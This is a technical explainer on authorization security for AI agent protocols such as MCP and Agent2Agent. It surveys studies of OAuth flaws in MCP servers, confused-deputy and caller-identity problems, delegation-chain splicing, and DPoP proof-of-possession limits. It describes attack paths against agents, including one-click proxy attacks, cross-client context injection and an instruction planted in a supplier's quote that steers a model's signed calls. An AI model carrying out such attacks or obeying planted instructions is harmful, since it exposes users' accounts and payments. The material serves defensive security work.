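To test them, the researchers connected using Visual Studio Code's Copilot and recorded the traffic. Their software matched each login request to the resulting code and token exchange. It could detect some flaws from the recording alone, and it sent altered requests to test for others. The researchers checked the consent pages themselves in a browser and counted a flaw only after confirming it by hand.

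| Flaw | What goes wrong | How the researchers tested for it | Servers affected, of 119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious registration | Anyone can register any redirect address | Registered a client with a malicious address | 114 |
| Blind trust in clients | The server accepts a client ID that nobody registered | Sent an invented client ID | 12 |
| Inconsistent layers | The MCP server requires PKCE from clients but omits it when it logs in to another service | Compared both logins in the recording | 12 |
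| Nested context pollution | The MCP server sends the client's redirect address through the browser and does not check it on return | Changed the address on the way | 7 |
| PKCE downgrade | The server accepts logins without PKCE, or with an unhashed verifier | Examined the recording, then removed or weakened PKCE | 81 |
| Consent page bypass | The user does not see the redirect address | Opened test links in a browser | 72 |
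| Open redirect | The server accepts a redirect address that differs from the registered one | Substituted another address | 28 |
| Weak state | The random value that links a response to its request is missing or predictable | Examined the recording | 3 |
| Code replay | A code works more than once | Redeemed a used code again | 6 |

The software raised 379 alerts, of which 325 were correct and 54 were false. The researchers found one flaw that it had missed. They give 325 as the total number of flaws, but the counts for the nine types add up to 335, and they do not explain the difference. Every server had at least one flaw, and 115 (96.6%) had at least one of the two registration flaws, malicious registration and blind trust in clients.

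Most of that 96.6% comes from 114 servers that let an anonymous caller register any redirect address. Whether their developers made a mistake is debatable, because open registration exists so that unknown clients can connect, and MCP's own specification recommended dynamic registration until November 2025. The danger is still real, and seven of the nine entries that the study added to the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities concern this flaw. But an attacker needs a victim to click a link and approve the request, so the figure does not mean that outsiders can take over accounts at will on 96.6% of the servers.

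Other flaws let an attacker impersonate a real client. With an open redirect, the attacker can use the ID of a well-known client and have the code sent to their own website. The consent screen then shows a name the user has good reason to trust. Zhou and colleagues found this on a server for editing documents and projects, which also accepted logins without PKCE. They present the two flaws as a chain in which the missing PKCE lets the attacker redeem the code, but enforcing PKCE would not have stopped this attack, because an attacker who writes the link can include their own challenge. PKCE would help against someone who intercepts a code from a login that the real client started.

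One MCP server for database management had a flaw in how it logged in to another service on the user's behalf. An attacker could change the redirect address that the server sent through the browser and have the victim's authorization code forwarded to the attacker's own website. This flaw affected 7 of the 81 tested servers that log in to other services this way.

The researchers used only their own accounts. They confirmed that the servers accepted the dangerous requests and tried complete attacks only in controlled environments.

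The 119 servers are about 5% of the OAuth servers in the study and are not a random sample. The researchers chose them because they supported dynamic registration, which partly explains the high rate of flaws in dynamic registration. If the 119 were typical of all 1,118 servers that advertised the feature, and none of the other OAuth servers had a registration flaw, the share among all OAuth servers would be about 44%, not 96.6%. Even that may be too high, because the researchers had to exclude 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may be better protected in other ways. The search engines also miss servers on private networks, so the study provides no evidence about them.

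## Servers and agent chains that lose track of the caller

Careful registration and consent achieve little if the MCP server then doesn't check who is calling. Suppose the invoice server makes its payments through a bank. The purchasing manager logs in to the bank once, and the invoice server stores the bank's permission in a single shared variable. The next day a stranger's program calls `approve_invoice`, and the server uses the stored permission to pay the invoice, although the stranger has neither stolen anything nor impersonated anyone.

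*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *caller identity confusion* for cases where a server gets authorization once, keeps it, and applies it to whoever calls next. For example, one real server for Slack, the workplace chat service, logs in with a powerful token when it starts and uses that token for every later call. Anyone who can call the server's tools can therefore read and post messages under that account. Slack can't detect the problem, because every request comes from the right server with a valid token. MCP lets a server keep authorization but does not specify whose requests it should cover. The paper attributes the problem to the way developers write servers rather than to MCP itself.

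### How common the flaw is

To measure this, Huang and colleagues built MCPAuthChecker and ran it on the source code of 6,137 MCP servers from public collections. It first finds the code that runs when a `tools/call` request arrives, which is difficult because developers register their tools in many different ways. It then follows the function calls to see whether a request can reach a sensitive operation, such as running a system command, and whether the server checks authorization on the way.

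Reading the code doesn't always show whether a check applies to the current caller or only looks up an old result. In unclear cases, MCPAuthChecker starts the server on the researchers' own machine, calls the tool and records whether the call succeeds without the server requesting authorization.

The researchers found insecure authorization in 2,846 servers, or 46.4%. Adding up their counts by category gives this breakdown:

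| Authorization | What the server does | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Runs the tool without any check | 1,279 |
| Cached | Checks once, for example at start-up, and reuses the result | 242 |
| Partial | Checks during calls, but relies on state in memory or applies the checks inconsistently | 1,639 |

The three rows add up to 3,160, so some servers must be in more than one. The researchers also list 2,554 secure servers, which leaves 737 that are neither secure nor insecure. Excluding those, 52.7% of the servers are insecure. The share was no lower among popular projects. Of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, 43 were insecure.

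These figures describe code, and an attacker also needs a running server to call. The study assumes that a legitimate user has already authorized the server and that the attacker can send it requests. The researchers did not test deployed servers or use real credentials. Storing the user's permission may be harmless on a stdio server because outsiders normally can't call it. MCPAuthChecker connected to local and remote servers through the same proxy, and the results do not separate the two.

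The live test has another weakness. Huang and colleagues say the tool checks whether a call succeeds under the existing authorization, but they don't mention repeating the call as a different user. A success therefore shows that the server did not request authorization again, but not quite that it would have accepted the call from someone else. The tool also missed 8% to 10% of the authorization it should have detected, which could make some safe servers look unsafe.

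A smaller check gives a better idea of how many servers an attacker could exploit. The researchers examined 87 widely used MCP projects and found 8 (about 9%) with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. Developers of two of the eight replied that others had already reported similar flaws. The check covers only this one severe kind of damage. The 46.4% is better read as the share of servers whose code probably wouldn't stop a second caller who could reach them.

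The remedy is to look up the caller's stored permission on every request. Huang and colleagues propose creating a session when a client connects and tying the token and client ID to it, but this relies on an opening handshake that the July 2026 revision of MCP removed. Their sample code also compares the stored client ID with a name passed in during that handshake. Client IDs are public, so an attacker could supply the right one.

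Under the current protocol, the server can take the user's identity from the access token it has just verified. The Model Context Protocol recommends this for other saved state, such as a shopping basket. The server stores the basket under both the user's ID and the basket's own identifier, and rejects that identifier if another user sends it. This separates users from each other, but the server must also record the client ID to separate two programs that the same user has connected.

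### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that uses its authority for someone who should not benefit from it. Norm Hardy introduced the term in a 1988 paper. The invoice server with the shared variable is a confused deputy because it uses the manager's permission at the bank to carry out a stranger's request.

The bank correctly identifies the invoice server as the sender of the payment request, so this is not impersonation. Stronger authentication between the two would not fix the problem. The error is inside the invoice server, which fails to connect the permission to the person who gave it.

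MCP has its own version of this problem, which affects *proxy servers*, meaning MCP servers that give clients access to another company's service. The other company often knows the proxy by one fixed client ID, no matter which MCP client is behind a request. If the invoice server is such a proxy for the bank, the attack works like this:

1. The manager connects the purchasing product to the invoice server and approves the invoice server's access at the bank. The bank's authorization server leaves a cookie in the manager's browser so that it doesn't have to ask again.
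2. The attacker registers a client of their own with the invoice server, with a redirect address on the attacker's website, and sends the manager a login link for it.
3. The manager clicks the link. The invoice server sends the browser on to the bank under its usual client ID.
4. The bank's authorization server finds the cookie, skips the consent screen and sends the browser back to the invoice server.
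5. The invoice server issues an authorization code for the attacker's client and sends it to the attacker's website. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can now use the bank through the invoice server as the manager.

This attack needs only one click, because the bank treats the manager's earlier approval of the invoice server as covering every client that connects through it. In ordinary phishing with a falsely registered client, the victim must also approve something.

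To prevent this, the Model Context Protocol requires proxies to ask for the user's consent themselves, separately for each client, before they send the browser to the other company. The consent page must show the client's name, the permissions it requests and the redirect address. The proxy must not set the cookie it later uses to check the response until the user approves, since otherwise an attacker could craft a link that bypasses the page.

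The attack, as Model Context Protocol describes it, relies on dynamic registration, which MCP has deprecated. Removing that feature would probably not prevent the attack, because an attacker could publish a client metadata document on their own domain, and a proxy that doesn't ask for consent would presumably accept that client too.

### What the invoice server receives from a chain

A proxy puts one program between the caller and the service, but a system of many agents can have several. Suppose the manufacturer adds a payments agent that approves invoices for all its departments. The purchasing manager asks the purchasing agent for pump seals, the purchasing agent asks the payments agent over A2A to pay for them, and the payments agent calls the invoice server over MCP with its own access token.

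The invoice server can verify this token and identify the payments agent. But it can't determine which manager or other agent prompted the request, or whether a manager was involved at all. If an intruder's agent gets the payments agent to accept a job, the invoice server receives the same kind of request under the same identity.

Instructions can also lose detail as they pass between agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how one agent summarizes the user's task and gives the next agent only part of it. The second agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running software but not the user. The payments agent may be told only to pay invoice INV-2041, not that the manager agreed to buy 500 seals at a certain price. The call passes authentication, but nothing connects it to what the manager authorized.

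If the payments agent presented the manager's token instead of its own, the log would record only the manager. Otsuka and colleagues argue that unmodified OAuth leads agents to either reuse tokens this way or rely on shared API keys with broad access, and that both practices destroy the accountability OAuth was meant to provide.

A2A does not stop agent chains from losing track of the caller, because it leaves identity to the HTTP connection. An early version of the A2A specification keeps identity information out of the messages. Each connection joins only two neighbouring agents, so an agent can authenticate only its direct caller.

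### Two flaws in Agent2Agent

Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABREAK*, examined what an attacker could do with these gaps. They used language models to break version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification into 929 statements, then built a model of the protocol from them, with 37 states and 76 transitions. They searched this model for attacks that remain possible even if every party follows every rule and turns on every optional protection. The search produced 17 candidates. Automated checks ruled out one, and the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand and confirmed 11. The specification's rules already prevented four of the remaining five, and the fifth was a duplicate.

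They consider two of the 11 the most severe, one of which is *multi-hop identity loss*. Suppose the purchasing agent asks the supplier's agent to arrange a delivery, and the supplier's agent passes the job to a carrier's agent. The carrier's agent needs a login for the manufacturer's warehouse system, so it replies that it requires authorization. The reply travels back along the chain, but A2A has no field for which agent needs the login or on whose behalf. So the manager receives a request that appears to come from the purchasing agent, and supplies the login. If the supplier's agent is malicious, it can copy the login in transit and use it later.

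Lotfi and colleagues propose that such a request should include a signed record of who started the job and which agents have handled it. They would also restrict each credential to one service and one agent's key.

The other is *cross-client context injection*. An A2A agent can use an identifier called `contextId` to remember a conversation across several tasks. A2A version 1.0.0 ties each task to the client that created it, but doesn't do this for contexts. A rival manufacturer that also buys from the supplier could log in to the supplier's agent as itself and start a new task with the purchasing agent's `contextId`. The supplier's agent might then draw on the first manufacturer's prices and approvals in its answer. The rival's messages also stay in the conversation and can distort later answers to the purchasing agent.

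The rival uses its own identity in this attack. The supplier's agent authenticates it correctly but still gives it access to someone else's conversation, much as the invoice server used the manager's permission for a stranger. The rival must know the `contextId`, which is difficult if it is long and random and has not leaked. The proposed fix is to record who owns each context and reject everyone else unless the owner has agreed to share it.

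For both flaws, the researchers built a small formal model and used software to search it for violations. The software found the attack, and the protection held after they added their proposed fix. This is good evidence that the specification allows the attacks, but they did not try them on deployed agents. A careful developer can add an ownership check that the specification doesn't require. The researchers also count vague guidance to developers as a flaw, and A2A's maintainers could reasonably regard some of that vagueness as intentional flexibility. Still, a developer who implements only what the specification requires gets no protection. The maintainers' technical steering committee has responded to the report and is working with the researchers on changes.

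### Token exchange

OAuth already has a way to identify both the user and the agent in one token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), also known as RFC 8693, describes how a program can trade a token it has received for a new one that suits the next service. The new token can identify only the user, which the standard calls *impersonation*, or both the user and the agent, which it calls *delegation*. An agent that sends the authorization server only the user's token can get only impersonation. To get delegation, it must also send an *actor token*, which identifies the agent.

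For the pump seals, assuming that one authorization server handles the whole chain, there are two exchanges:

1. The purchasing agent sends in the manager's token and its own actor token. It gets back a token for use with the payments agent, which names the manager as the user and the purchasing agent as the actor.
2. The payments agent receives this token with the request. It sends it to the authorization server with its own actor token and asks for a token for the invoice server.

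The main contents of the second token would be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://invoices.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "invoices:approve",
  "sub": "purchasing-manager",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "purchasing-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` names the user. The outer `act` names the current agent, and each `act` inside it names an earlier agent. The chain runs from the manager to the purchasing agent and then to the payments agent. The other fields give the authorization server that issued the token, the server that should accept it and what the token permits.

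When the authorization server signs the token, as it usually does, the nesting proves to the invoice server only that this authorization server wrote the chain and that nobody has changed it since. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that the authorization server assembles the chain alone, without separate proof from the agents that delegated the work. The token contains no evidence that the purchasing agent meant to pass on this job, or that the manager wanted this invoice paid.

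Under the standard, the invoice server may base access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. It can refuse the payments agent, but it must not refuse a request because the purchasing agent appears earlier in the chain. If the invoicing company no longer trusts the purchasing agent, it has to get the authorization server to stop issuing tokens for chains that include it. The optional `may_act` field helps with this by naming a party that may act for the user, which the authorization server can check before each exchange.

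*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* (February 2026) argues that a compromised agent can get an uncompromised authorization server to sign a false delegation chain. The server must check that the user's token and the actor token are each valid, but it doesn't have to check that they belong to the same job. Suppose an attacker controls a purchasing agent and has stolen the credential of a refunds agent that has only worked for a different manager. The purchasing agent submits its own manager's token with the refunds agent's credential, and the server returns a properly signed token under which the refunds agent acts for the purchasing manager.

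The write-up bases its argument on the text of the standard and reports no test on a live system. The attack also requires a genuine credential for the refunds agent, and an attacker with that credential can already impersonate the agent elsewhere. The splice lets the attacker combine the refunds agent's access with the purchasing manager's, and it leaves a log that identifies the wrong agent as responsible. A `may_act` field that names only the payments agent would prevent the splice if the authorization server enforces the field, but it would not help if the attacker had compromised the payments agent.

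### Who can write the chain

With token exchange, agents can't edit the chain because they don't have the authorization server's signing key. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that shows what can happen without that separation. In the experiment, a reimbursement claim passed from a client through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. Each participant signed its requests with its own private key. A separate record of what the patient's side had authorized travelled along the chain, protected by a single secret key that every component that wrote or checked the record had a copy of.

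The system rejected 14 of 15 planned attacks, including replayed requests and altered amounts. The researchers then gave the hospital's agent the shared key, as the design allowed, and had it raise the authorized maximum from €120 to €9,000, recompute the record's check value with that key and sign the request under its own name. The insurer's agent accepted the request. Every signature was valid, and the sender really was the hospital's agent. The shared key could only show that someone with the key had written the record, and the hospital's agent had the key.

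The one planned attack that succeeded added the right to approve reimbursements to an intermediate step. The software checked that the expected agents appeared in the right order, but it did not compare their permissions. The `act` field has the same limitation. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording a chain does not narrow any agent's authority along it. The invoice server receives only the final permissions and can't tell whether an intermediate agent widened them.

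Processing time does not seem to be the obstacle to better records. With all the prototype's checks on, security processing took a median of 5.1 milliseconds per run, and the message grew from 513 to 3,870 bytes. These figures come from one machine and exclude network delays, but 5 milliseconds is very little compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

Agreeing on a format is harder. Liu and colleagues propose a new field with one record for each handover. The authorization server signs every record, the delegating agent can sign it too, and no handover may grant wider permissions than the one before. But the agent's signature is optional, and without it the invoice server again has to rely on the authorization server's signature alone.

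Other drafts address overlapping problems. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to keep and disclose a chain, because the 2020 standard has no common rules for this across successive exchanges. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a description of an actor that works in several types of token. Another IETF draft would carry the user's identity through A2A calls. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no widely deployed token format with a cryptographically verifiable delegation chain. They also noted that servers have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions from one step to the next.

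This matters most between companies. The manufacturer and the invoicing company would normally run separate authorization servers. If the manufacturer's authorization server wrote the first part of the chain and the invoicing company's authorization server copied it into a new token, the invoice server has to trust both authorization servers.

### Gateways

Within one company, a simpler arrangement is to send all calls through a central *gateway* that identifies the caller. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes one used in production in front of dozens of MCP servers. Before the company had the gateway, each team chose its own authentication method. Some servers had no authentication, some used one API key for all callers, and a few used full OAuth.

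An employee now logs in to the gateway once through the company's normal login system. The gateway keeps the resulting token and gives the client a *session handle*, a string that stands for the login. The client sends the handle with each call. The gateway looks up the token, renews it if necessary and forwards the call with whatever credential the MCP server needs.

Some systems accept only a shared service account. Before the gateway uses that account for an employee, it checks that the employee is allowed to use it, and it logs both identities. Without this check, anyone who could reach the tool would get all the account's permissions, and the gateway would be a confused deputy. When an agent acts for an employee, the gateway uses token exchange, so the token identifies both the agent and the employee.

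The main benefit is that the company has one record and one place to cut off access, so nobody has to contact every server team when someone leaves. Kumar and colleagues report that a security reviewer once asked what every agent had done for every user in the past month, and a single query answered it.

If the gateway stops, no agent can reach the tools behind it. Backup gateways make this less likely, but they don't limit the damage from a break-in. The gateway stores employees' tokens and the keys to service accounts, so an intruder could act as any employee who is logged in, and the MCP servers would accept the calls as normal. A stolen session handle is also dangerous, since it works like a bearer token unless the gateway ties it to a particular client. However, a gateway keeps the keys to the systems behind it off employees' laptops, where credentials often leak. Adopting one therefore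 replaces many small risks with one large one, which is probably worthwhile if the company can protect one system much better than it could protect dozens.

It can't make that tradeoff for anyone else. The invoicing company sees the manufacturer's gateway as just another client. Its invoice server receives the identities of the manager and agent behind a call only if the gateway passes them on, and the company has to trust that the gateway identified them correctly.

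## Proving possession of a private key

A copied bearer token would be useless by itself if the invoice server also required a fresh signature made with a private key that only the purchasing agent's client holds. OAuth has a standard way to require such a signature when a client requests a token, and another to require one each time the client uses the token. MCP supports the first through an optional extension, and its maintainers were still working on support for the second in November 2026.

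### Challenge and response

In the simplest kind of proof, the server chooses what the client has to sign:

1. The client sends its public key, or a reference to a key the server already has.
2. The server sends back a random number *r*, the *challenge*.
3. The client returns *s* = Sign(private key, *r*).
4. The server runs Verify(public key, *r*, *s*).

The signature doesn't reveal the private key, and even someone who has collected signatures on millions of messages can't produce a valid one for a new message. An eavesdropper who has recorded every earlier exchange therefore can't answer the next challenge unless the server repeats an old one. If challenges have 128 random bits and the eavesdropper has a billion recorded answers, the chance of a match is 10⁹/2¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁰.

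If the client signs only *r*, though, a malicious server can misuse the signature. Suppose the purchasing agent connects to a malicious price-comparison server. That server requests a challenge from the invoice server and passes it to the agent's client as its own. The client signs it, and the malicious server uses the signature to log in to the invoice server as the client. To prevent this, the client should sign both *r* and the address of the server it means to reach.

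A challenge also adds a round trip, so many protocols let the client sign the current time instead. The server has to accept signatures for a short while after that time, because messages take time to arrive and clocks differ. A copied signature still works during this window unless the server records which ones it has accepted.

### Signed client authentication

With a method called `private_key_jwt`, a client proves its identity to the authorization server with a signature instead of a secret. The authorization server has the client's public key on file. When the client wants a token, it signs a *JSON Web Token* (JWT), a compact set of named fields with a signature attached. For the purchasing product, the fields might be:

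```json
{
  "iss": "https://purchasing.example/client.json",
  "sub": "https://purchasing.example/client.json",
  "aud": "https://login.example.com",
  "iat": 1796119200,
  "exp": 1796119260
}
```

The first two fields give the client ID, and `aud` (audience) identifies the authorization server. The last two give the times of signing and expiry in seconds since 1970, which here are 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026 and one minute later.

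Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials* describes an optional extension that uses this method for agents that log in on their own behalf, with no user present. The extension also allows client secrets but recommends signed JWTs, which expire quickly and don't require the client to send its key. The official MCP software development kits (SDKs) support both.

OAuth's earlier rules let a client put the authorization server's token address, instead of its issuer, in the JWT's `aud` field. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 JSON Web Token (JWT) Client Authentication* (Jones, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) credits three researchers at the University of Stuttgart with discovering that this was unsafe. A client reads these addresses from the authorization server's metadata, and it can verify the issuer but not the others. An attacker's metadata can therefore list the honest server's token address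 alongside another address that the attacker controls. If the client copies the honest address into `aud` but sends the JWT to the attacker's address, the attacker gets a JWT that the honest server will accept.

The attack requires a client that uses the same ID and key at both authorization servers. This is likely in MCP when a client uses a client metadata document, because its ID is then the same everywhere. Jones and colleagues now require `aud` to contain only the issuer, and authorization servers must reject any other value. MCP's extension applies the same rule.

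The JWT is also reusable until it expires. Jones and colleagues' example lasts an hour and has no unique identifier. If an agent with no user sent such a JWT, anyone who copied it could request tokens from the same authorization server for the rest of the hour, unless the server had another way to reject reused JWTs. A one-minute lifetime is much safer.

Even when all this works, the signature only reaches the authorization server. The client receives an ordinary access token and sends it to the invoice server in the `Authorization` header, without a signature. A thief who finds the token in the invoice server's log can use it as before. The method does protect refresh tokens, because the client has to authenticate with its key at every renewal. But a desktop product can't use one key for all its users, for the same reason that it can't keep a shared secret.

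### How DPoP works

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) requires a signature with every request. WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) dates the standard to September 2023 and notes that the social network Bluesky requires it. FAPI 2.0, a set of OAuth rules for banking and other high-risk uses, accepts either DPoP or binding the token to a client certificate.

According to Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, the client generates its own key pair, so each copy of a desktop product can have a different one and nobody has to register it. The client sends a signed proof with its token request. The authorization server checks the proof and issues a token tied to the client's public key. The main contents of the token for the invoice server would be:

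```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://invoices.example.com/mcp",
  "sub": "purchasing-manager",
  "exp": 1796122500,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCORZNYy-..." }
}
```

The `jkt` field is the key's *thumbprint*, a hash of the public key written in a fixed format:

jkt = SHA-256({"crv":"P-256","kty":"EC","x":"...","y":"..."})

The authorization server signs the token, so a thief can't replace the thumbprint with another key's. If the token is just a random string, the invoice server can get the thumbprint by querying the authorization server about the token.

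To approve the invoice for the pump seals, the client now sends two credentials:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: invoices.example.com
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: approve_invoice
Authorization: DPoP eyJhbGciOi...
DPoP: eyJ0eXAiOi...
```

The `DPoP` line holds the proof, a JWT that the client has just made for this one request. Without its signature, it decodes to a header and a set of fields:

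```json
{
  "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256",
           "x": "l8tFrhx-...", "y": "9VE4jf_O..." }
}
{
  "jti": "e1j3V_bKic8-LAEB",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://invoices.example.com/mcp",
  "iat": 1796119200,
  "ath": "fUHyO2r2...",
  "nonce": "eyJ7S_zG..."
}
```

In the header, `typ` marks the JWT as a DPoP proof, `alg` names the signature algorithm and `jwk` is the client's public key. Each of the other fields limits where or when someone could reuse the proof:

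| Field | Content | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `jti` | A random identifier for this proof | Using the proof twice, if the server remembers identifiers |
| `htm` | The HTTP method | Using it with a different method |
| `htu` | The address, without any query | Using it at a different address |
| `iat` | The time of signing | Using it long afterwards |
| `ath` | A SHA-256 hash of the access token | Using it with a different token |
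| `nonce` | A value the server recently sent | Preparing proofs far in advance |

Fett and colleagues list twelve checks for the invoice server, which it can run in any order. Six confirm that the request has exactly one `DPoP` header, which holds one well-formed JWT with all required fields, the correct type, an acceptable signature algorithm and no private key. The server also verifies the signature with the key in `jwk`, checks that the proof's method and address match the request, compares the nonce if it has sent one, and checks that the proof is recent. For the twelfth check, the hash in `ath` must match the access token, and the thumbprint of the key in `jwk` must match the `jkt` in the token.

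The signature check alone does little to identify the client, because the caller supplies the key used to verify the signature. Anyone can generate a key pair and sign a valid proof with it. The thumbprint check rejects such a proof, because only the client's key matches the thumbprint that the authorization server put in the token.

The nonce is optional and works like a reusable challenge. If the invoice server requires a nonce and the client doesn't have one, the server refuses the request with status code 401 and supplies one. The client then tries again with that nonce. The server can send later nonces with its normal replies, which avoids further round trips.

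DPoP proves to the invoice server only that the caller has the same key as the program that obtained the token, not whose key it is. An attacker who registers a false client and gets the manager to approve it can use DPoP with their own key and pass all twelve checks. Fett and colleagues state that DPoP is not a method of client authentication, though a client can use it together with one.

### Four attackers

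An attacker who has only the access token can't use it at a server that enforces DPoP. They can't sign with the client's key, and a proof signed with any other key fails the thumbprint check. This protects tokens in leaked settings files and in logs that omit the proof. A server that accepts both bearer and DPoP tokens must reject a DPoP token presented as a bearer token, since otherwise the attacker could leave out the proof. A server that doesn't know about DPoP would probably accept the token without a proof, so issuing DPoP tokens doesn't protect them there.

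An attacker with both the token and a captured proof can resend them to the same address until the proof expires. The attacker might find both in the invoice server's log if it records full request headers. Fett and colleagues recommend accepting proofs for only seconds or minutes, which defeats a thief who reads the log the next day. To stop a faster thief, the server needs to remember each `jti` until its proof expires. DPoP does better against the kind of redirected traffic Mitiga demonstrated, where the client sends its requests to the attacker's machine. The client would write the attacker's address in `htu`, so the invoice server would reject the proof.

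An attacker who can make the client sign is in a much stronger position. Malicious code inside the purchasing client can request proofs for any call it likes while the client is running, even if the key can't leave the machine. Fett and colleagues see no feasible way for DPoP to defend against this. An instruction planted in a supplier's quote has a similar effect without malicious code, because the client signs the call that the model has chosen.

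The signing client also chooses the time in `iat`, so this attacker can prepare proofs for later and use them from elsewhere. If the token expires in 55 minutes, one proof for each second makes 3,300 proofs. At 524 characters each, the length of an example in the standard, they total about 1.7 megabytes. The `ath` field stops them from working with any later token, since the attacker can't hash a token that doesn't exist yet. If the server requires a nonce and changes it every five minutes, the proofs work only until the server stops accepting the current nonce.

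The attacker in this case may be the legitimate user. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on a bank computer and copies them to another machine to avoid the bank's audit controls. They point out that without nonces, a caller proves only that they have a proof, not that they have the key.

An attacker with *a copy of the private key* and the token can sign new proofs anywhere, and the invoice server can't distinguish them from the client's own. An attacker who also has the refresh token can renew access. Where the client stores its key is therefore important. If a client kept its key in the same plain text file as its tokens, anyone who read the file would get both. In the Drift thefts, DPoP would have stopped the thieves only if Salesloft had kept the private keys where the thieves couldn't reach them. Hardware that never releases a key prevents copying,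 but a program that can get the hardware to sign is still in the third attacker's position.

### One address for every tool

In many web services, the method and address of a request show most of what it does. Reading an invoice might be a GET request to `/invoices/2041`, and approving it a POST request to `/invoices/2041/approve`. A DPoP proof for the first request doesn't work for the second.

In MCP, a harmless `tools/list` request and a call to `approve_invoice` are normally both POST requests to `/mcp`. The tool's name and the invoice number are in the body, which DPoP does not sign. The July 2026 revision also puts the MCP method and the tool's name in the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers, but DPoP doesn't sign those either. A proof that the client made for `tools/list` therefore also fits a call to `approve_invoice`, for any invoice. Fett and colleagues left out the body and most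 headers to keep DPoP simple, and they rely on the encrypted connection to protect that data.

That is usually enough while a request is in transit. The weak point is where encryption ends, often at a load balancer or gateway in front of the MCP server. An attacker who controls that machine can change the body of a live request, and the proof will still pass. If they only copy the token and the proof, whether they can reuse them depends on how well the server detects replays.

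| What the server checks | What someone with the token and a copied proof can do |
|---|---|
| The time of signing | Call any tool the token permits, repeatedly, until the proof expires |
| The time, and a separate list of used identifiers on each machine | Make one call through each machine that hasn't seen the proof |
| The time, and one shared list of used identifiers | Make one call of their choice, but only if theirs arrives before the client's |
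| The same, with a signature over the body | Deliver the client's own call, once, if it arrives before the client's |

The problem in the second row is realistic. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, the July revision removed sessions so that a server can run on several machines behind a simple load balancer without a shared session store. Strict replay detection requires some shared storage again. If ten machines each keep their own list of used proofs and the load balancer chooses between them at random, a copied proof has a 90% chance of reaching a machine that hasn't recorded it. The attacker can also keep resending the proof until all ten have.

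The list is small. At 1,000 requests per second and a two-minute window, the server has to store 120,000 identifiers, which take up less than 4 megabytes if it keeps a 32-byte hash of each. It is harder to make every machine check the same list before acting on a request.

So even strict replay checks guarantee only that a proof works at most once, not that it works for the call the client meant to make.

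### Signing the whole request

*HTTP Message Signatures*, which the IETF published in 2024 as RFC 9421, can provide that guarantee. The client chooses parts of a request and signs them together. To include the body, it first puts a hash of the body in a header called `Content-Digest`, then signs that header:

```http
Content-Digest: sha-256=:X48E9qOo...:
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@target-uri" "authorization"
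  "content-digest");created=1796119200;nonce="b3k2...";
  keyid="purchasing-key"
Signature: sig1=:dMT2K9xw...:
```

The invoice server hashes the body it received, compares the result with `Content-Digest` and verifies the signature. If an attacker changes INV-2041 to another invoice number, the hash no longer matches. If they also change the hash, signature verification fails. An exact copy of the request would still pass, so the server has to store used nonces here too, or it might pay the same invoice twice.

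The standard lets the client and server choose which parts to sign. If the invoice server doesn't require `content-digest`, a client can omit it and the body is unprotected again. The server also needs a way to match each key to its caller, and could use the thumbprint in a DPoP token. Any gateway that reformats the JSON on the way, even by removing a space, changes the hash and breaks the signature.

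MCP could instead add a hash of the body to the DPoP proof, since DPoP allows extra fields. A more general draft hosted by the IETF (2025) replaces `htm` and `htu` with fields that each protocol defines. For MCP, these could be the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. Neither approach would help against an attacker who can make the client sign a proof, because the client would sign the attacker's invoice number too.

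Judging by the reimbursement experiment by Donno and colleagues, the signatures would add only milliseconds. A DPoP proof adds about half a kilobyte to each request. Clients also have to make a new proof whenever they repeat a request, including after a network error.

### WIMSE and EPOP

An IETF working group called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) is drafting a related system for *workloads*, its term for running programs. An issuer, for example the manufacturer's cloud platform, gives each workload an identity token that links the workload's name to its public key. The workload sends this token with each request, along with a short-lived *proof token* that it signs with its private key. The proof token includes the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique identifier and a hash of the identity token. If the request has an access token, the proof token can also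 include a hash of that.

A DPoP proof has a similar structure, but its key isn't tied to a name. With WIMSE, the invoice server can learn that the caller is the manufacturer's payments agent if it trusts the issuer. That condition is reasonable inside one company, but between companies someone first has to decide which issuers to trust and for which names. The WIMSE proof token doesn't cover the request body, so, like a DPoP proof, it doesn't protect the contents of a tool call. The WIMSE group is also working on a version that uses HTTP Message Signatures, which could protect them.

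In *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (EPOP), Ambekar (2026) proposes that the client send its access token and proof in a single signed envelope rather than side by side. One advantage is that the proof doesn't depend on HTTP headers. The May version of the draft lists MCP among the protocols it could serve, along with messaging systems such as Kafka. EPOP also lets a client replace its key, whereas DPoP ties a desktop client's refresh token to one key for as long as the token lasts.

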